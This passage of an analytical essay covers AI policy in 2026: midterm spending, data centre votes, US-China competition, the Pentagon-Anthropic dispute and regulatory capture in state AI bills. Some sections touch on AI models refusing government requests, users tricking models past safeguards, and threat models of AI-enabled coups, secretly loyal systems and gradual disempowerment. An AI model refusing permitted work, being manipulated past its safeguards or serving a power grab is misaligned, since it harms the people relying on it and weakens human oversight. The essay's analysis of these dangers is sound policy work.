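Public First's results show how strong the swing was. The network supported candidates from both parties for the same reason, so if voters had been choosing based on AI policy, the Democrats and Republicans it backed should have done about equally well. In the races Gage lists, all four of the Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party evidently mattered much more than AI.

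The industry also kept most of its money out of the close contests in November. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. About 74% had gone to primaries, according to CNBC figures relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Primaries are more useful here because a swing between parties can't decide a contest within a single party.

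The most expensive primary was in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Opponents of regulation got the result they wanted although they were outspent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. If the aim was to deter other legislators from writing AI laws, the victory came with a setback. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

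The money didn't always secure agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Many of its advertisements weren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". This tactic is consistent with Brennan and Lomasky's argument, since it is easier to give people a side to cheer for than to persuade them about the regulation of AI models.

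But a lobby can stop a law without winning many elections. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and a Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. The midterms tested whether money could decide who gets elected to Congress, which is harder than slowing legislation.

### The votes on data centres

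Voters also had a direct say on the data centres that house AI. On 3 November, 41 local measures about data centres were on ballots in ten states, and voters favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other trackers' counts differ slightly, but all show heavy defeats for data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall went against the data centres. It also cites a campaign group's claim that the industry and its allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

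If that ratio is even roughly right, well-funded interests suffered a striking defeat. A national swing doesn't explain it well, because CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which "big majorities", including many Republicans, opposed a local data centre.

Yet Olson might not have been surprised by this result, because the neighbours of a proposed data centre are few, live close together and may each expect a higher electricity bill. That makes them more like the two farmers who agree to drain a meadow than a nation of indifferent consumers. They also voted on the measure directly, so the result did not depend on legislators whom the industry could lobby.

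*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists these voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Many of the measures capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. The voters weren't choosing rules for frontier models. A data centre could meet the cap and still train a dangerous model, and the cap could also rule out a site used only to stream films.

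Politicians still noticed the anger. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a campaign group found the state still issuing some of them. Abbott lost to a Democrat who called it a pause "in name only". His opponent had an incentive to tell voters that the state wasn't fully enforcing the pause, but few people would notice if the rules for testing AI models weren't fully enforced either.

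### What the polls add

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" one. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But a voter can name any number of major factors, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that people worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Data centres also ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a pre-election Wisconsin poll, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

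The best evidence on frontier rules is a CNBC survey that included a question about AI development itself. In it, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause work on advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to carry on. A larger majority, 63%, would oppose a data centre within ten miles of their home.

Answering a pollster's question commits voters to nothing, and "rules" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a licence. The survey doesn't show which of these voters would accept more expensive or less capable products in return, or which would punish a senator who voted against the rules. A politician has to care most about the voters who would punish that senator, and they may be a much smaller group than 52%.

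### Evidence that would settle it

The new Congress will be a better test than the election of whether Leading the Future's money influenced politicians. Many of the network's candidates had little record on AI, according to NDTV Profit. If those who won oppose safety rules more often than members of the same party from similar districts whom the network didn't support, its money probably bought influence. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by looking at members who narrowly won their primaries, since the network would have had less chance to pick people who already agreed with it and were sure to win.

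Olson's and Callander's pessimism will look exaggerated if Congress passes a law that costs the leading developers a lot, no other organised group profits from it, and it survives after the public has moved on.

Finding out whether voters reward prevention will take longer. Three legislators who wrote state AI laws ran for Congress in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won, and Bores lost. We can't conclude anything from three races, especially as Public First helped all three men and the winners were Democrats in a Democratic year. A study like Healy and Malhotra's would need several elections in which some legislators had voted for preventive AI rules and comparable ones hadn't. Those elections would also have to come before any serious AI disaster, because after one, voters might be rewarding the clean-up instead.

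## Whether governments slow the AI race or join it

A government can make its own AI developers slow down, but not those of a rival country. Even if its voters reward it for preventing accidents, it may fear losing to that rival more than it fears an accident.

### The race between two countries

Two countries can replace Firm A and Firm B in the earlier game, with the same payoffs. Each government either makes its developers work carefully or lets them go fast. As before, going fast gets a country 1 more than being careful, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are careful than if both go fast.

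The state solved this problem between firms with an expected fine of more than 1. Nobody can impose that fine on the United States or China. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them.

The countries could punish each other instead. Suppose the US can impose a trade ban that lowers China's payoff by 2 and its own by 0.5. China would gain only 1 by going fast, so the threat is large enough to deter it. But once China has gone fast, imposing the ban would leave the US another 0.5 worse off, so China may not believe the threat. The regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' game had the same problem, because it lost money whenever it enforced the rules.

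A long relationship makes threats more believable. When the game was repeated, a player gained nothing by cheating if it valued each round at least half as much as the one before, assuming its rival noticed after one round. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheat gains 1 in each of them and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile only if *d*^*k* is at least ½, where *d* is the value of each round relative to the one before. The minimum *d* is 50% if the rival notices after one round, 71% after two and 84% after four. Inspectors who catch cheating quickly therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, but Koonin doubts that inspectors could do this for AI.

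Countries need no enforcer if their leaders are frightened enough of the risk. The gain from racing is only 1, so if leaders believe that their own racing adds a danger worth more than 1 to their own country, they will be careful whatever the rival does.

### Governments that want to win

American leaders mostly talk as if losing the AI race were the bigger danger. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters in November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) On 26 September, the day after the White House announced talks with China about AI safety, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to stifle the technology, according to the Associated Press.

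Other governments are spending heavily too. Mark and Morison report that the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI a month after the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion American project to build data centres. Governments also want to use AI themselves. In a 2024 British survey, 37% of the public bodies that replied already used it and about 70% were testing or planning uses. A government that counts on AI for growth, cheaper services and better weapons has its own reasons to want faster progress.

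The same aim shapes the White House's campaign against state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order said America was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. In 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law overriding many state rules and called Utah's bill on frontier developers "unfixable" before the bill failed.

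Federal *preemption*, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, needn't weaken regulation. One good national law might be better than fifty mediocre state laws, and easier for companies to follow. But preemption without a federal standard would remove existing state rules without replacing them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override state rules, and California's disclosure law was still in force.

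Congress will find it hard to push the president in the other direction. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with the votes of all 260 House Democrats and 56 Senate Democrats, an override would need 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks both parties would already accept some measures, including stricter controls on selling chips to China and a requirement that companies protect their models from Chinese theft. The chip controls would help America win the race. The security requirement might also slow it, since Wiblin suggests that companies should have to fix their security before training more powerful models.

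### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. In 2026, the US Defense Department punished a supplier for insisting on limits.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract banned using Anthropic's model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally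 keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Hegseth had misused it and violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under that law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such a decision but called the error harmless. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected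 a contract term, not because of its public statements.

The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its contracts, while the California ruling blocks the wider designation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

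The Pentagon has a serious argument. Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights wars. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges saw evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted that soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. A military would be unwise to buy a model that might refuse requests in combat.

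But the department could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the California judge's finding that the department had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the model was a danger to it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions hinder it.

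In the race between firms, the state was supposed to fine the developer that took fewer precautions. Here it penalised a developer for keeping a restriction on how soldiers and spies use its model. The dispute shows that officials who want to use a technology may be poor judges of what its limits should be. It doesn't show that the government would punish a company for careful testing, because the restriction concerned only how the model was used.

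### When Washington held models back

The same administration also delayed several models in 2026, which is the best evidence that a government can restrain developers while it is racing.

In mid-June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned that users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

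The White House made a milder request of OpenAI that month. Altman told his staff that it wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

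A government can stop a model within days and without a new law. But the order to Anthropic lasted about two weeks, and one reason it ended may have been fear of losing the race. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. A ban on foreign users also protects a country's lead, so it isn't clear how much of the order was restraint and how much was competition.

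One of the government's requests would have reduced safety testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until it had secured American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The same week, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

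The US government has done little to make its delays more predictable. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The federal centre that tests models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, adds that the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports and that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politicians soften the findings, though others hope it will bring the centre more money. When officials approve a model for one customer at a time, using criteria that outsiders haven't seen, the public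 can't tell whether their decisions reflect caution or favouritism.

### The talks with China

In September Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

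Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, quoting Xi as wanting AI to stay "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, so neither government has told the public what would count as breaking it.

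The agreement also does not limit the race. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

A warning channel would still be useful, and it is inexpensive and needs no inspectors. If AI agents from an American company accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But the channel wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

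### A treaty that worked

Countries have cooperated against a shared danger without a world government. CFCs, chemicals once common in fridges and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits to a near-total ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

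The treaty had several advantages that AI shares only in part.

| | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Other chemicals could cool a fridge | Narrower AI can do some of the work, but nothing else promises the same military and economic advantage |
| **Trade penalties** | Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty | Countries could withhold advanced chips, as long as few companies can make them |
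| **Firms that stood to gain** | DuPont, a large producer, could sell the substitutes | Testing and security companies, and perhaps a leader that wants to freeze its lead |
| **Detecting cheats** | Scientists can measure CFCs in the air | Large data centres are visible, but not what they are training |

The biggest advantage was probably that cutting CFCs was worth it even for a country that did it alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates from the 1980s that the cuts would cost the US $21 billion. The estimated benefits to the US were about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion if none did, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The US therefore wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments would be in the same position with AI only if they came to believe that their own companies' models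 were a great danger to their own citizens.

Trade penalties helped with countries that cared less. Members lost little by refusing to trade with the few countries that hadn't joined, so the threat was credible. Access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose, but the US is using chips to stay ahead rather than to reward a rival for accepting safety limits. Chips may also not provide leverage for long. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says China is ordering few of the best American chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks it is many years behind.

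There was cheating even under this treaty. In 2018 scientists reported, from air measurements at sites including a mountaintop in Hawaii, that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No instrument can detect a secret training run from that far away, so an AI agreement would need inspectors inside data centres, or chips that record their own use.

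### What a state might do with the most powerful AI

Winning the race creates a danger of its own, because someone in the winning government will control the technology.

Taking or keeping power illegally has always required many people's help. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and clerks, a small group that controlled the machines wouldn't need to persuade anyone. They worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who keep the strongest models to themselves.

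One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how awkward this is. A government can reasonably object when a company's product refuses an order, yet soldiers saved the Russian parliament by refusing one. A refusal written into a public law, which courts could interpret, might be easier to defend than one in a company's terms of service.

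*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that requires neither a plot nor a rogue AI. States look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In rich countries, taxes on personal income and social security contributions bring in about half of government revenue, according to the OECD. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax a few AI companies instead. When taxes on wages provide half of a government's revenue, a general strike would cost it up to that half. If they provided only 5%, the government could ignore the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think that culture and the economy would also come to depend less on people, and that each change would speed up the others. For example, a richer AI company could buy more political influence and use it to win weaker rules.

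People who do little paid work can still have power because they vote. Politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset pensioners, for example. But this power depends on fair elections, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might find it easier to tamper with elections.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since they too can raise money without taxing workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So income that doesn't depend on workers may do most harm where institutions are already weak. But Norway still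 needs its people for nearly everything except oil money, and a country with very capable AI might not.

A defender of regulation can also reply that leaving AI to the companies wouldn't remove either danger. A company that controlled the most powerful AI could seize power too, and it would depend even less on voters. The worry is that too few people would control AI, whether they run a government or a company. That is a reason to oppose a government owning or secretly directing the leading developer, but hardly a reason to oppose it requiring developers to publish their safety tests.

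### Tests of restraint

We would learn the most from seeing whether a government holds back when doing so means losing its lead. If Washington held back a dangerous American model while a Chinese one was about to overtake it, we would have good reason to think that the US government puts safety above winning. The delays in June don't show this, because they were short and American companies were ahead.

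The dialogue with China would be stronger evidence of governments slowing the AI race if it produced a written text, and stronger still if one government used the warning channel to admit an accident before the other found out. The strongest evidence would be the two governments allowing inspectors into each other's data centres, because only inspections make a lapse easy to see in the two-country game.

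At home, we should look at whether officials publish their reasons for delaying a model, and whether they treat companies that have quarrelled with the government the same as others. The full D.C. Circuit could settle part of this by deciding how far the Pentagon may go in punishing a supplier. The fear that states will stop needing their citizens will take much longer to test. An early sign would be a government becoming harder to vote out after taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages.

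## Whether AI companies have captured the rules written for them

The race with China gives a government one reason to go easy on its AI developers, and the developers' own advice may give it another. Officials ask for that advice because developers know the technology better than any legislator does, but it may serve the companies better than the public.

Critics accuse AI companies of weakening the rules meant to restrain them. They also accuse some companies, above all Anthropic, of asking for strict rules because those rules will burden their rivals more. Both are accusations of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

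### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people see capture behind almost any disappointing rule. They think an accuser should have to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong;
2. that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry tried to bring about the move and did enough to explain a good part of it.

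Suppose a council plans to close pubs at 11pm but settles on midnight after the landlords complain. A critic who calls this capture has to show that 11pm was better for the town and that the complaints changed the decision. The council might have chosen midnight anyway because the last bus leaves then.

An industry's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because almost every rule leaves somebody better off. Evidence that an industry hoped to capture its regulator isn't enough either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new railway commission, because it would satisfy the public while its supervision remained "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting what the commission would do.

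The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we could look for it in the statutes an agency is supposed to carry out. This works when an agency strays from its statute, but not when the dispute is about what the statute should say. A bill's first draft can't serve as the standard in those disputes, since it may contain mistakes that the industry is right to point out.

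Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *weak capture* from *strong capture*. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. If lobbying cuts a safety law's net benefits from 10 to 4, the capture is weak. If it cuts them to −2, the capture is strong. Weak capture is a reason to repair a law, while strong capture is a reason to replace or repeal it.

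### Interviews and news reports

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They asked which kinds of industry influence mattered most in AI policy. The most common answers were:

- *agenda-setting* (15 interviews), or steering which problems policymakers discuss, for example by warning that regulation would lose the race with China;
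- *advocacy* (13), such as private meetings and dinners with legislators;
- *academic capture* (10), such as funding researchers whose work suits the company;
- *information management* (9), or choosing what officials get to see.

The experts mostly feared that rules would be too weak or never be made. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, though little such policy existed at the time.

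Interviews like these can show how influence works. For example, a congressional staffer may return calls from a lobbyist who used to be her boss. But 17 interviews are too few to establish how common each method is, especially because Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by convenience and showed them a list of methods before asking which mattered. The researchers also didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. An expert who saw a lobbyist get his way can't be sure that the legislator would have decided differently without the lobbying.

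Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or harmful, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or disputed readings of existing law, such as copyright and privacy law.

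This evidence shows which tactics journalists reported around four big events, but most of the cases don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may be right, or legislators may ignore it. The EU heard that argument many times and still adopted duties for developers of general-purpose models. A company that breaks copyright law has wronged authors, but it has captured the law only if it also persuaded officials to change the law or not to enforce it.

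### The lobbying bill

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was a record for the company. Anthropic had spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of the year, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, bringing their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million and $3.8 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half alone, roughly as much as in earlier years.

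*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter and $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. The companies' disclosures for that quarter add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two under one from lobbying law. The different definitions mean the companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher.

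These totals show that the companies care more about federal policy than they used to, but not what their lobbying achieved. They also combine money from opposing sides, since Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells them, does not. Groups that feel threatened by AI also lobby. The trade body for American record companies paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

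Lobbying is also a small part of what the industry spends on politics. Anthropic's $40 million gift to a political nonprofit was 19 times its lobbying spending for the quarter. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) cites the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that AI executives who met President Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him. After the meeting, Trump said the industry should police itself. The sequence looks bad, but he had opposed strict AI rules long before then, so a critic would have to show that the money changed his policy.

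### How California's SB 1047 changed

The best place to look for capture is the drafts of a bill, because we can compare what companies asked for with what legislators then changed. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks.

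Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee in a letter on 23 July that it would not support SB 1047 as it stood, and listed the changes it wanted. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, amended it on 15 August.

| | Before | What Anthropic wanted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalties before any harm** | State could sue over an inadequate safety plan | Only for missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Only if harm or danger was imminent |
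| **New regulator** | Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished; main duties moved to an existing agency |
| **False safety certificates** | Perjury | No criminal penalties | No new criminal penalties |
| **Prices for computing and models** | Same price list for all customers | Drop the rule | Dropped |
| **Cloud providers' checks on customers** | Required | Drop the rule | Kept |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

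Some of the other amendments made the bill stricter. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state, and that auditors who knowingly made false statements would face penalties. These changes are real, though Calvin worked for a group that backed the bill and so had a reason to describe the compromise favourably.

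There is good evidence that Anthropic caused some of the changes. They came about three weeks after its letter and closely matched several of its requests, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted some of the company's proposals. But start-ups had also complained about the pricing rule, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, warned Wiener on 7 August that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there, according to CoinGeek.

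It is much harder to say whether the public lost out. Brookings argues that the limit on lawsuits before any harm occurs, which Anthropic had requested, greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. The threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a weak substitute. Anthropic had already argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. A state office with no experience of building models might have forced every developer to make the same mistake.

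So the change moved the bill towards what the industry wanted, and a developer helped bring it about. Whether it was also capture depends on how well California's officials would have judged safety plans, which we can't know because they never got the chance.

In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

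In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A governor acting for the industry would be unlikely to ask for a law that covered more companies. But he also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was used in risky settings. Wei and colleagues had found companies making a similar argument, that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. Newsom may have got the idea from the companies or from the academics and Democratic politicians who also opposed the bill, but his letter doesn't show which.

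### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how California should regulate frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of models. Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along similar lines, and Newsom signed it that September.

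The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September. TechCrunch reported that technology companies had fought such audits in other bills as too burdensome. The industry didn't write the experts' report, so we can use it as an independent standard for the bill, and dropping the audits moved the bill away from that standard. But the companies' opposition to audits in other bills doesn't show that they got this requirement removed. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of Wiener's, and Wiener may have dropped the audits to avoid another veto.

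The finished law looks a lot like the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Developers must publish a safety plan, and the state doesn't dictate its contents but can penalise them for failing to publish it, breaking it or lying about it. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, as Anthropic had wanted. The main omission is a rule that would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had contributed, which is the part of Anthropic's proposal that could have cost it most. OpenAI also got part of what it asked Newsom for in August 2025, which was to treat companies that met comparable federal or European standards as complying with California's. The law allows something like this, but only for incident reports and only under federal standards that the state has approved.

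Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, but said that developers should have to disclose more about their tests. A company that only wanted the weakest possible law would have had no reason to ask for more disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act lost more before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026.

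| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Releasing a dangerous model** | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No such ban |
| **Maximum penalty, first violation** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Maximum penalty, later violations** | $30 million | $3 million |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Supervision** | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

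For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 0.1% of that revenue to 0.01%. The EU could fine the same company up to 3%.

TechCrunch reported that Hochul had proposed the changes after lobbying by the technology industry. That makes the RAISE Act the clearest of the three cases on the second part of the standard and a fairly good one on the third. There are other possible explanations for the changes. They brought the law closer to California's, which makes it easier for companies to follow both. Trump had just signed his order against state AI laws, so New York may also have wanted a law that looked less unusual. But neither reason explains the smaller penalties very well, since two states can require the same safety plan and still punish violations differently.

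If this was capture, it was weak capture, because New Yorkers will learn more about frontier models under the amended law than they would with no law. The veto of SB 1047 is harder to fit into Carpenter and Moss's scheme, because weak and strong capture both require a rule to capture. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about this case, in which companies succeed by getting no rule.

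### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. In his account, which fits Stigler's theory, Anthropic is both the Baptist, who supports rules on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from them.

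Amodei answered a week later that SB 53's main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

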